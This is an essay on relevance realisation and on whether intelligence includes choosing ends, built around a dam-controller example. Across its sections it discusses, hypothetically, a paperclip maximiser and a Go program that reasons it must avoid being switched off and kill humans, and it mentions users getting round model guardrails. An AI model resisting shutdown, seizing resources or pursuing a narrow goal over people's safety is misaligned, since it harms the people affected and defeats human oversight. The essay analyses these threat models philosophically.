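Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI for decades, thought the mistake was to begin with neutral facts. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, the important consequence may be that it can now pour tea or, if it is cleaning the cupboard, that it can now wipe the shelf. A programmer could list the facts relevant in each context. But the robot would then have to recognise its context from certain features, and those features would be relevant only in some broader context. Dreyfus called this "a regress of contexts".

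Dreyfus believed that people avoid the regress because they are already involved in a situation when they think about it. Someone who has driven for years sees a gap in the traffic without having to infer it from coloured shapes. An operator who has worked at the dam for twenty years can hear that a sound in the turbine hall is wrong without reviewing the sounds one at a time. On this view, which Dreyfus took from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, skilled people rarely have to look for what is relevant because it stands out to them.

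This is a convincing description of what expertise is like, but it doesn't explain what produces expertise. Dreyfus says that our "background familiarity" with the world lets us work out what is relevant when something unfamiliar happens, but he doesn't explain how. He admired the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's theory, in which past experience leaves the brain with a repertoire of stable patterns of activity. A new stimulus tips the brain into one of these patterns, so the brain doesn't have to search a list. But training can give an artificial network this kind of repertoire too. Dreyfus's objections work well against programs made of explicit rules, but the theory he preferred gives little reason to think that only a brain could do better.

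Some computational proposals also do without a central search. Murray Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars suggested that many specialised processes run at the same time and feed a shared workspace. At the dam, one process might track power prices and another the river, and the river process would take over the workspace when the water rose unusually fast. This would remove R2D1's queue of implications, but something would still have to determine how urgent a signal must be before it interrupts.

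A more recent suggestion is that concepts help an agent tell what is relevant. Shea's *Concepts at the Interface* (2024) argues that concepts connect general reasoning with special-purpose resources such as perception and emotion. Thinking of a flood would presumably bring to mind rising water and a feeling of alarm, but not the colour of the gatehouse. Heemskerk and Piccinini, in *Predication as Structural Representation*, report Shea's view that concepts partly solve the frame problem and partly get around it.

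### Relevance realisation

Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012) argued in *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science* that the problem of working out what is relevant recurs throughout the study of the mind, and that the ability to solve it is becoming the test of whether a process counts as cognitive. They call this ability relevance realisation.

Relevant things have nothing in common except that they are relevant. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) compare relevance with fitness in biology. No trait makes an animal fit in every environment, so biologists study the process that produces fit animals rather than look for such a trait. Similarly, a theory of relevance should explain how agents keep adjusting to their situation.

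In the 2012 account, an agent works out what is relevant without using a definition of relevance. It divides its limited resources between opposing strategies. It can exploit what it knows or explore, specialise or stay general, and focus or spread its attention. The controller might spend most of its computing time on the price forecast and a little on sensors that rarely matter. While the forecasts remain accurate, it can concentrate on them. If the river starts to behave strangely, it should spread its attention more widely.

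It is easy to imagine a program that works this way, and Jaeger and colleagues, including Vervaeke, treat that as a limitation of the earlier account. They also object that the account takes the agent's goals for granted. There is no agreement on a rival theory either. *What active inference still can't do* disputes a recent claim that active inference, a popular framework in cognitive science, has solved the problem of relevance, and says researchers generally accept that nobody has fully explained how agents determine what is relevant.

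### The argument that relevance can't be computed

Jaeger and colleagues go much further than saying that the problem is unsolved. They argue that relevance realisation is not an algorithmic process at all, and that every organism can do it, including bacteria, while no machine can. They borrow Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. The main argument has six steps:

1. Organisms live in a large world, where nobody can list in advance all the features that might be relevant or all the problems that might arise.
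2. An algorithm works only inside a small world, a formal frame that fixes beforehand what it can represent and do.
3. So before an algorithm can solve a problem, something has to turn a messy situation into a well-defined problem, by picking out the relevant features.
4. If another algorithm did that, it would need a frame of its own, and so on without end.
5. Organisms do pick out relevant features.
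6. So whatever organisms do, no algorithm can capture all of it.

They support the first step with an argument about evolution. When an organism acts, it changes which actions are possible next, for itself and for others. This creates possibilities that were not in any earlier description of the world, so a complete list of possibilities could not have existed. They argue that rules of thumb don't help, because an agent has to recognise what kind of situation it is in before it can pick the right rule.

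The first two steps use "in advance" in different ways. Suppose the controller reads text messages as well as gauges. Its designers can easily specify the set of all messages of up to a thousand characters, but they could never list all the situations those messages might describe, such as a landslide, a wedding on the riverbank or a mass of eels in the turbines. An algorithm needs a fixed set of possible inputs and operations, but it doesn't need a list of everything its inputs might be about. Humans are in a similar position, since everything they learn about the world reaches them through a limited number of nerve cells.

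Jaeger and colleagues could reply that a string of characters describes a landslide only to someone for whom landslides matter. They hold that nothing can be relevant to a system that doesn't want anything, and that only living things have goals of their own. But this reply depends on a view about where values come from, and no longer on the impossibility of making a list.

The regress in the fourth step can end as Kant's regress of rules does, in something that responds without needing a further rule. A trained network can respond to features of a message without a second program choosing them first, though it may pick out the wrong ones.

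Jaeger and colleagues also draw an analogy with Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They ask why anyone should expect to formalise the whole world if even mathematics can't be fully formalised. Perhaps nobody can, but organisms don't realise relevance completely either. Bacteria swim into danger as well as towards nutrients, and people lock their keys in the car. To separate organisms from machines, Jaeger and colleagues would have to show that algorithms must always miss something that organisms catch, which doesn't follow from every formal description being incomplete.

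They allow that a computer might imitate relevance realisation, although they think the imitation would be superficial and partial. The difference between imitating and doing may be important for the conceptual claim, but it matters much less for the capability claim. Although a simulated storm makes nobody wet, a simulated decision that the crack matters more than the evening price would open the dam's gate if the program were connected to it. A good enough imitation would therefore do everything the dam's owners needed.

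The argument is still useful as a warning. A controller that receives only gauge readings can't find out about the wedding, however cleverly it processes them, and whoever chose the gauges couldn't have foreseen everything that would matter.

### Language models and relevance

Computers once did well only where people could specify the rules, and they couldn't manage an open conversation or a trip to the shops. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) describe this as a truce between minds and machines that language models have broken. The models passed the tests of common sense that researchers had designed to be hard for them. Barandiaran and Almendros still deny that the models are autonomous agents, partly because the models don't generate their own goals.

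Part of the explanation is that a language model calculates how strongly each word in a text should influence its reading of the others. It does many of these calculations in parallel, rather than going through stored sentences one at a time. It avoids R2D1's fate even though it examines the irrelevant words, because examining them takes little computation and it can give them very little weight.

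*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tested twelve models on a version of the frame problem, one of them also in a compressed form. Each model played a city guide and read ten facts about the city, including that a car had broken down in the street, the trains were late, the mimosa was in bloom, and an apartment building could collapse at any moment. When a visitor wanted to go to the library, the model had to say which facts affected the route and which it could ignore, and then suggest a way there. It also had to revise the plan to allow for a closed path and a train trip to a museum afterwards.

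Each model answered five times without seeing any examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored every answer out of ten on six criteria, including selecting relevant information and adapting to the changes. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 out of 60, GPT-4o 47.0, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. Small open models did far worse, and Microsoft's Phi-1 scored zero every time. The ordinary version of Meta's three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 averaged 5.4, while the version trained to follow instructions averaged 27.8.

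This is weak evidence about the frame problem. Oka used a single scenario and no human graders, and GPT-4o marked its own answers along with the other models', although it saw numbers in place of their names. The prompt also made the task much easier. Dennett's robots had to find one fact among everything they knew, whereas Oka's models chose from ten facts that somebody had already written down. Oka in effect asked the models to list what to ignore. Dennett's robot R2D1 was making such a list when the bomb went off, but the strategy works well when there are only ten facts and no deadline.

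A harder test comes from *Realize What Matters*, in which Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026), in *Realize What Matters*, turned the theory of relevance realisation into a method for answering questions about large collections of documents. Their system, R3Con, works in three stages:

1. A language model reads each document and summarises what it contributes to the question. It then does this again for every document, with the other documents' summaries in view.
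2. The model chooses a structure that suits the question, such as a table or a graph, and fills it in from the original documents.
3. A program-writing agent uses the summaries and the structure to work out the answer.

The second reading is meant to catch facts that become relevant only in light of other facts. Theologitis and colleagues illustrate this with Bram Stoker's novel *Dracula*, which consists of letters, diaries and newspaper reports. They asked how many people Dracula kills on the voyage to England and during his stay there. A newspaper report mentions an unidentified corpse tied to the wheel of a ship. In his log, a separate document, the captain writes that he intends to tie his hands to the wheel. Neither passage alone shows that the captain is one of the victims. R3Con found all thirteen deaths, and none of the nine other methods in the comparison did.

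R3Con also did better on two sets of questions about real documents. On CorpusQA, which requires combining information from hundreds of documents, it answered 70.64 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 50.76 per cent for the best of nine other methods using the same language model. On Loong, which also tests reasoning across many documents, R3Con scored 37.43 per cent and the best other method scored 29.01. Without its first stage, the repeated search for what is relevant, R3Con's scores fell to 52.58 and 23.96 per cent, so most of its advantage seems to come from that search. R3Con also slightly outscored Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running the much more powerful Claude Sonnet 5, at less than a third of the cost.

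An ordinary computer can therefore do a useful part of relevance realisation, including reassessing the importance of old information in light of new information. Jaeger and colleagues can accept this, because they deny only that an algorithm could do all of it. R3Con also reads every document three times to get these results, twice to summarise it and once to fill in the structure. But the results make it harder to believe Fodor's conclusion that computation can't handle facts whose relevance depends on other facts.

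### When something outside the task matters more

R3Con always starts with a question somebody has asked. Suppose a dam's owners use it to find last year's revenue in a thousand company documents, one of which reports a growing crack in the dam. If the system works as intended, it will leave out the crack because it has no bearing on last year's revenue.

Oka's scenario has a similar gap. For someone on the way to the library, an apartment building that may collapse is a reason to take another street. A human guide might also wonder whether anybody was still inside and call the emergency services. None of the six criteria rewards this, so a model could get full marks while treating the building only as an obstacle.

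Dennett retells a puzzle of McCarthy's in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. That misses the point of a puzzle, but it might be the best idea at a real river. The wording could be identical in both cases, so a solver has to tell from the circumstances whether it must stay within the terms of the problem.

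Suppose the controller reads a message about children camping on an island below the dam. If harming them would cost the company nothing, a controller good at its task will discard the message, as it would leave the village out of its calculations. A less capable one might at least pass the message on to an operator by mistake.

A language model in charge of the gates would probably know better, in one sense. It was trained on the writing of people who would put the children first, and it would almost certainly say yes if asked whether the campers mattered more than the evening price. But in the middle of a revenue calculation, it would have to consider that question without being prompted, and its training or instructions would have to give the answer enough weight to stop the release.

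The owners could add an instruction to stop whenever something more important comes up. If the controller then checked whether every fact might matter to anything at all, it would end up like R1D1, still checking when the storm arrived. It could instead reserve a small part of its effort for matters outside the task, as proposed in the 2012 account of relevance, and spend more when something looked odd. That would limit the effort spent on checking, but the controller would still need to recognise that children on the island are a reason to keep the gate shut and that ducks usually aren't.

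## Whether intelligence includes choosing ends

An operator who knew about the children on the island and released the water anyway, to get the evening price, would have done something terrible. Philosophers disagree about whether this would also show a fault in the operator's reasoning. If it would, a controller that does the same thing lacks part of intelligence. Otherwise, the controller could have any level of intelligence and still have goals that give no weight to the children's safety.

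### Hume and Kant

David Hume thought that reasoning could never supply the caring. *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) calls reason the "slave of the passions", and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Reason discovers how ideas are related, as in mathematics, and what the facts are, including what causes what.
2. These discoveries move people to act only if they already want or fear something.
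3. A desire doesn't describe the world, so it can't be true or false.
4. Only something that can be true or false can contradict reason.
5. So reason alone can neither produce a desire nor show that one is mistaken.

Someone can work out by reason that the water will reach the island in forty minutes, but knowing this will stop them only if they don't want the children to drown. Hume accepted that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. But he allowed that a desire can be called unreasonable if it rests on a false belief, such as the belief that the island is empty.

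Kant thought reason could do more than Hume allowed. In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argues that a person can test an action by asking whether everyone could act on the same principle and whether it treats other people merely as tools. A company that profits by exposing villagers to a flood risk they never agreed to is treating them merely as tools, and for Kant that is a reason to stop, whatever the directors feel. Kant must therefore reject Hume's second premise and hold that seeing that an action is wrong can by itself move someone not to do it. Many philosophers doubt this, because some people seem to know what is right but feel no motivation to do it.

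Some current writers on AI take Kant's side. An essay in Aeon about whether people could build artificial souls defines autonomy as the capacity to question our own motivations, which it says decision theory leaves out. In *A Darkness unto Itself* (TripleAmpersand Journal, 2026), the philosopher Reza Negarestani argues that rational agency depends on commitments that an agent can justify, criticise and revise in light of reasons. Negarestani thinks current AI systems are becoming more able to act without becoming rational in this sense.

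But Kant's view of reason is not quite a view of intelligence. The *Groundwork* says that it takes no great acuteness to see what duty requires, and Kant argues in a 1795 essay that even a nation of devils with enough understanding could set up a workable state. He apparently saw no contradiction in a clever devil. His view therefore gives good support to the claim that reason includes judging ends, but less reliable support to the conceptual claim about intelligence.

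### Mudd's warning and Downes's dissent

Sasha Mudd's *Aeon* essay, *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation*, applies this old dispute to AI. Mudd argues that the field has adopted Hume's picture, because it judges a system by how well it achieves goals that come from outside. Neely explains that this picture is attractive because a company can specify an objective, measure the results and sell them. Mudd warns that ends nobody debates become defaults, such as profit, speed, growth and engagement, so that "what cannot be justified openly is smuggled in as architecture". People used to machines that predict and serve their wants may also lose confidence in "asking what ends deserve our allegiance in the first place".

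Downes disagrees with the conclusion and objects that Mudd leaves out Hume's moral sense. The omission matters because Hume thought that people feel approval and disapproval when they consider an action from a general point of view, setting aside their own interests. A follower of Hume can therefore condemn the release of the water as strongly as Kant would, and can ask whose feelings the word "revenue" expresses. So Mudd's warning about hidden defaults doesn't depend on Kant being right. The conceptual claim does need something like Kant's view, because on Hume's account a controller without a moral sense lacks a feeling but may still be fully intelligent.

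Neely turns the warning into a test for companies. For every important AI system, the executives should be able to name its objective, who chose it, the trade-offs they accepted and the date they will review it. If an engineer at the dam copied "revenue" from an old contract, the company would fail the test because its executives couldn't name who chose the objective.

### The orthogonality thesis

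Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) is the best-known modern statement of the view that intelligence and ends are separate. Bostrom defines intelligence as something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of this skill could in principle go with more or less any final goal. For example, an artificial mind might want only to count the grains of sand on an island or to calculate digits of pi for ever.

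Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Hume's theory would support the thesis, but Bostrom argues that the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some moral beliefs motivate anyone who holds them, an agent could have other desires strong enough to override them. It could also be extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs, or have a mind so alien that it contained nothing like beliefs and desires.

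Bostrom also discusses a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about pain in the normal way except that he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is, because by intelligence he means only skill at planning, and the man could still be excellent at that. Bostrom makes the same argument about objective moral facts. Perhaps every fully rational agent would understand and act on them, but an agent can be a superb planner without being fully rational.

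This makes the thesis easy to defend, but it also means that Bostrom has not refuted Kant, because the two are talking about different abilities. Bostrom chooses the narrower one because it best predicts what a system will do, and because a machine that fails every moral standard could still be very powerful.

The thesis is also only about what is possible. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* criticises people for showing that hostile AI is possible and then treating it as likely. The criticism is fair, because we can't infer how often engineers would build a mind with a terrible goal from the fact that such a mind could exist. Bostrom did say that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values, but that prediction is separate from the thesis.

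### Is the paperclip maximiser brilliant or stupid?

Bostrom's most famous example is an AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. If it became much more capable than people, it might turn everything within reach into paperclips, including us. This sounds stupid to many people, but the AI would be highly intelligent by Bostrom's definition.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing two cases. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, recalls an argument that began when the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed programming a superintelligence to maximise human happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine might measure happiness by counting smiles and then fill the universe with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard and others answered that no intelligent machine would confuse smiley faces with happiness. They are right if the machine's goal is happiness, because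 it would be making a gross mistake about what happiness is. But if its goal is the number of smiles, it would have made no mistake, and the fault would lie with the people who gave it that goal. The paperclip maximiser is an example of the second case, and it knows that its makers didn't want what it is doing.

*Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Erik Larson, Engelsberg Ideas, 2026) suggests that thought experiments of this kind reveal more about our own intuitions and fears than about AI. The intuition that the machine is stupid does seem to be about us. A person who devoted their life to paperclips would almost certainly be ill or confused, because such a life would frustrate their other needs, but a machine need not have other needs. In Aristotle's terms, the machine has enormous cleverness and no practical wisdom. Calling it intelligent or stupid does not change our forecast of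 what it will do.

### Müller and Cannon: two meanings of intelligence

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that the choice of word matters after all, because the standard argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two ways. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set the argument out like this:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
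2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They accept both premises on a charitable reading. But premise 1 uses "intelligence" in a general sense, for a machine that is like us but much better at nearly everything, while premise 2 uses it in an instrumental sense, for skill at reaching a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

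Using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout causes other problems. General intelligence seems to include thinking about goals, as people do when two of their goals conflict. People sometimes revise their goals after reflection and act on the new ones, so it would be odd if a far more capable mind couldn't. Müller and Cannon can't see where the danger would come from if intelligence is purely instrumental. A chess program plays superbly but has no information about the world beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to work out that it could win more often by taking over the electricity supply or getting rid of its opponents, which would require reasoning about more than chess.

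People often set aside the goal of winning a game. An adult playing chess with a small child may lose on purpose, or stop because something more important has come up. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved Go program. Believers in the risk expect it to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but nobody expects it to think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call the line between these thoughts arbitrary. They ask why a machine that can work out what is relevant would stop before realising that it should reflect on its goals.

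But the line simply separates thoughts that help the program win from thoughts that don't. Staying switched on would help it win, and so would robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, whereas the thought that some things matter more than Go would not. A machine with excellent judgement within its goal would find every useful thought and have no reason to act on the other kind. Similarly, a general can decide to give up a battle without asking whether the war is just. Widening the frame is therefore a different ability from questioning the goal, even though people usually have both.

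### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He grants that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, since by definition it can think about anything we can. How often it would do so is an open question, but he expects it would almost never change its goals.

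Suppose the paperclip maximiser compares its current goal with preserving ecosystems. Its only standard for judging which goal is better is the number of paperclips that would result. Switching would mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its current goal, just as the reservoir controller would choose revenue again.

Häggström does describe a case in which the paperclip maximiser would change its goal. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems threatens to smash the maximiser and every paperclip it finds, but promises to look after a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain, if the maximiser adopts the same goal. The maximiser accepts because this leads to more paperclips, and so changes its final goal by purely instrumental reasoning.

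Häggström answers the claim that the Go program can't have certain thoughts by distinguishing the ability to consider a statement from the ability to conclude that it is true. More intelligence, for example, makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. He says that to a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, "killing all humans has negative utility" simply means that killing them leads to fewer wins, so the statement is false if the number of wins stays the same.

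This part of the reply is too hasty, because a superintelligent machine would also understand what people mean when they say killing is bad, and might agree that it is bad in that sense. Häggström has a better answer for this case. The machine could agree that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments or increase suffering, and still ask why it should care.

It would have to care only if three disputed claims were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that anyone who knows them will act on them. Häggström doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out. He concludes only that some existential risk remains, though he personally puts the risk from AI over the next hundred years at roughly 10 per cent.

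Häggström also concedes that part of his case is circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an intelligent machine couldn't recognise a worthier goal and adopt it. Häggström answered that if it did, making paperclips had never been its final goal. That is true by definition, but only if minds have stable final goals. His reply is enough to answer Müller and Cannon, because it shows that a machine with one fixed goal could be both dangerous and unmoved by ethics, but it doesn't show that an advanced AI would have such a goal.

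People have several goals, and when they criticise one, they usually do it from the standpoint of another, as when a parent asks whether a career is worth so many missed evenings. The maximiser has no second goal from which to criticise the first. Häggström suggests that human flexibility may be a symptom of confusion, since most of us have no clear idea what our final goals are. That confusion may also make it possible to reason about ends.

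### Working out what a vague end amounts to

One view, between Hume's and Kant's, is that people reason about their ends largely by working out what those ends consist of. Aristotle said that we deliberate about what contributes to an end, not about the end itself. The philosopher David Wiggins pointed out in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975) that both the causes and the parts of an end contribute to it. For example, buying a train ticket is a means to a good holiday, while walking in the mountains is part of one. Somebody who wants a satisfying career or a good life is usually looking for a description of it that is definite enough to act on and that they can accept as what they wanted, rather than for the means to achieve it.

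Aurel Kolnai had argued in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962) that people deliberate mostly because they have several competing ends. Henry Richardson's *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) combines the two ideas. If ends conflict, making them more specific may remove the conflict, and we can judge a proposed version of one end by how well it fits with the others. The parent might keep both ends but revise them, deciding that being a good parent means being at home most evenings and that success at work doesn't require the next promotion.

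Suppose the dam's owners replace "maximise revenue" with "run the river for the good of the valley". An optimiser could treat the valley's good as an unknown ranking and try to learn it. It might ask the villagers about 500 imagined situations and find the ranking that best predicts their answers. Bostrom allows for this by distinguishing between changing a final goal and changing one's beliefs about what that goal is. The method works if the villagers already have a settled ranking. But someone who has never considered how many fish are worth one flooded cellar may not have an answer until they think about it. The optimiser could then predict their conclusion accurately without knowing whether they had thought about it well.

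The optimiser could instead search for the set of ends that fits together best, but the easiest way to stop ends from conflicting is to have fewer of them. If people in the valley stopped caring about fish, their remaining ends would fit together better, and a paperclip maximiser, which has only one end, would meet this standard perfectly. Richardson's requirement is stricter, because he also wants ends to explain and support one another. Even so, a program would face a practical form of the regress of objectives, since it would need to know which ends were too important to drop, and that was one of the questions it was supposed to answer.

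Humans have no formula for this either. The Aeon essay on artificial souls observes that someone looking for happiness or composing jazz often doesn't know what success would look like. They try something, find that they can't live with it, and try again. A language model can already take part in such a process. It can propose three accounts of the valley's good, identify one that leaves out the farmers, and revise it when somebody objects. Its makers trained it by optimisation, so optimisation doesn't seem to rule out reasoning about vague ends. But a high score can't prove that an optimiser's account of the end is right, because the score itself depends on an account of the end.

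The same difficulty affects the paperclip maximiser, though less severely. Before it can start, it has to settle whether a paperclip too small to hold paper still counts. A person would ask what paperclips are for, but the machine's goal doesn't include their purpose, so it needs a definition that leaves nothing to interpret.

### Intelligence that begins before there is a goal

The discussion so far has taken the agent as given and considered what it should want. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, think that this leaves out the most interesting part. They criticise Legg and Hutter's definition, which starts with an agent, an environment and a goal, and argue that general intelligence starts earlier, with the formation of the problems that somebody will later solve. Giving the agent a universal goal that included all others would not avoid this objection, because whatever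 the agent did to achieve some of those goals would work against the rest.

They use "open-ended intelligence" for the process through which agents, their boundaries and their values take shape together. One of their examples is a large market, where buyers and sellers haggle over the same goods and at first arrive at very different prices. As information spreads, the prices converge on something like a going rate, which no one had in mind at the start. The rights to the river might emerge in a similar way. Farmers, anglers and the power company would quarrel over each release of water until they could all predict one another's habits, and only then would there be an accepted view about how much the fish should get.

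Weinbaum and Veitas propose a measure for a population P of interacting agents at time t:

Int_t(P) = F(I_t(P), OC_t(P))

I is how closely the agents' behaviour fits together, and OC, or operational complexity, is how many different things the population can do. A crowd of people who ignore one another has high OC but low I, while a squad marching in step has high I but low OC because everyone does the same thing. Intelligence requires a balance of the two, but the formula doesn't specify F, the function that combines them.

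This is a plausible account of where many ends come from, and it fits the valley better than a story in which one person picks an objective. But the measure doesn't distinguish good ends from bad ones. A price-fixing cartel or a competent invading army could score well on both quantities. Weinbaum and Veitas mention that a cancerous cell can be as stable as a healthy one. So their process may produce ends without judging them. Someone who sides with Kant would still ask whether the valley's settled habits were fair to the people who lost the quarrel.

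### Did values have to come with intelligence?

Heylighen, who studies complex systems, gives a biological version of the idea that ends and intelligence develop together. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, so some conditions are good or bad for it from the beginning. Even the membrane of a single cell lets food in and keeps poisons out. Natural selection added further safeguards that act before any harm is done. For example, an animal that spits out bitter berries can avoid being poisoned. Following the psychologist Donald Campbell, Heylighen calls these safeguards vicarious selectors, because they stand in for natural selection. People have a huge number of them, from pain to a sense of fairness, and they often conflict.

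From this Heylighen builds an argument against the orthogonality thesis as a description of real minds:

1. In living things, knowledge and values evolved together, and values direct attention to what is relevant.
2. Without such a filter, an agent would have far too many possibilities to examine.
3. A single fixed goal can't act as the filter, because working out how every possibility affects the goal is the very task that is too big.
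4. So an agent devoted to a single goal could not be intelligent enough to overpower humanity.

Some very large numbers support the second premise. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, chess has some 4 × 10^88 possible games, more than there are particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms. A paperclip maximiser that tried to remove every obstacle would have to plan for hurricanes, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and for how its precautions affected one another.

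The first premise is about history, and history alone can't show what any intelligence must be like. Flight in birds evolved together with feathers, but bats and aeroplanes fly without them. Heylighen's own account of language models supports this objection. He credits them with remarkable intelligence but says they have no inherent values, because they don't have to keep themselves alive. They have only preferences acquired from human writing and feedback. So intelligence needs at most some filter for relevance, not the kind of values that evolved in us.

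The third premise remains, and chess is evidence against it. AlphaZero, a program made by Google DeepMind, plays far better than any human and has the single goal of winning. By playing against itself, it learned which positions tend to lead to a win, so it looks mainly at moves that lead to those positions rather than examining 10^88 games. It narrows its search using something like values, all of which serve that one goal. Evolution works similarly in Heylighen's own account, since the taste for sweetness and the fear of snakes both stand in for fitness. A paperclip maximiser might likewise acquire an aversion to rust and an interest in iron ore. The argument rules out a machine that tries to consider everything, which nobody could build anyway, but not one that has learned what usually matters for making paperclips.

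Heylighen could answer that chess is a closed world, and that a filter learned for one purpose would fail in an open one, where surprises come from every direction. A competing concern, such as fear at the crack of a twig, can save an animal intent on something else. This is a serious point, closely related to the capability claim, but it implies only that single-mindedness is a handicap, not that it is impossible. A maximiser could also do great damage without a complete list of obstacles, as a mining company can.

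Heylighen's case is strongest for language models. He says that a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production will never suggest feeding people into the factory, because nothing like that is a plausible continuation of the texts it learned from. He goes too far in putting the probability at zero, because human writing includes war plans and crime novels. He also accepts that models need guardrails against users who want to build bombs, and that users can sometimes get round them. If a model can explain how to make a bomb once its guardrails fail, its knowledge and its values are at least partly separable.

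Still, Bostrom expected an AI with a simple goal to be easier to build than one with human-like values. The first machines that could talk about almost anything, though, learned to do so from human writing, which is full of human values. There may also be a middle position between intelligence being compatible with any goal and its being compatible only with the right one. Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with suggesting that an intelligent machine, as it revises its goals, might settle on one of a limited number of stable ones, depending on the goals it started with.

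Heylighen's claim also implies a prediction that engineers could test. He says that forcing a model to pursue a single measure would make it less creative and adaptable, even in pursuing that measure. If he is right, a language model retrained only to maximise the dam's revenue should get worse at predicting that the eels in the turbines will soon cost the company money.

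## Deciding when to stop thinking and act

A dam controller has failed if the water reaches the children on the island before it works out why it should keep the gate shut. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence leaves out limits on time, but a dam controller has to act within them. Researchers have turned much of the problem of timing into optimisation, though someone still has to specify how bad it is to be late.

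### The right time

In *Of deliberation*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle notes that one person may reach the right conclusion quickly and another slowly. He therefore holds that deliberating well means reaching the right conclusion in the right manner and at the right time. He also repeats a common saying that people should deliberate slowly but act quickly once they have decided.

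Even a perfect plan fails if it comes too late. An essay for the website Edge gives the example of pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car, where a decision that takes more than a few seconds is useless. A late plan can also do harm, since opening the dam's gates at six in the evening might make room for a storm, but opening them at midnight would add to the flood.

The moment can also change which act is right. Aristotle observes that nobody throws cargo into the sea for its own sake, but any sensible person will do it in a storm to save the ship and its crew. He offers no rule for recognising such occasions, and thinks people have to judge for themselves what each one calls for, as they do in medicine and navigation. He adds that some acts, such as theft and murder, are never right.

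### Putting a price on thinking

Herbert Simon proposed satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a preset standard, called the aspiration level, and then stopping. For some problems, the best level can be calculated. Suppose the controller examines schedules one at a time, each is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and each examination subtracts 2 from the final payoff. If the best schedule so far is worth z, examining one more will improve on it by (100 − z)²/200 on average. This equals 2 when z is 80, so the controller should accept the first schedule worth at least 80. If each examination subtracts 8, the level falls to 60.

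The statistician I. J. Good proposed a more general standard in 1971, type II rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald then developed a method for estimating the value of an individual computation, which is the expected improvement in the agent's choice minus the utility lost through the time it takes.

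Suppose the best schedule the controller has found is worth 70. Ten more minutes of search have a 30 per cent chance of finding one worth 90, and if they don't, the controller keeps the one it has. The expected gain is 0.3 × (90 − 70) = 6. If each minute of delay reduces the value of the schedule by 0.5, the loss over ten minutes is 5, and the controller should keep searching. If each minute reduces it by 1, the loss is 10, and the controller should act. The two choices are equally good at 0.6 a minute. Doctors make a similar comparison, usually without numbers, when they decide whether to order another test.

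On this account, thinking is worthwhile only if it might change what the agent does. A sharper forecast has no value if the agent would still choose the same schedule. This explains what was wrong with the proofs that Dennett's robot R1D1 worked through. But the robot couldn't solve the problem by estimating the value of every possible proof, because that would take as long as R2D1's labelling.

The estimates can also be wrong. The 30 per cent probably comes from earlier searches, which may have been on quieter nights. A program that considers one step at a time may also stop too soon. If two ten-minute checks reveal a better schedule only when their results are combined, each looks worthless by itself, and the program will do neither.

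### Waiting before an irreversible act

Sometimes an agent should wait even though it has finished thinking, because it will soon get information that it could not have worked out by thinking. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made this point about decisions that destroy natural environments.

Suppose the dam's owners could enlarge the reservoir by permanently flooding a side valley. The project is equally likely to be worth 20 or −10, and a year of measurements would show which.

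- If they flood the valley now, they can expect 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−10) = 5.
- If they wait, they will go ahead only if the answer is 20. They can expect 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 a year from now. With a discount of 0.9 for the delay, that is worth 9 today.

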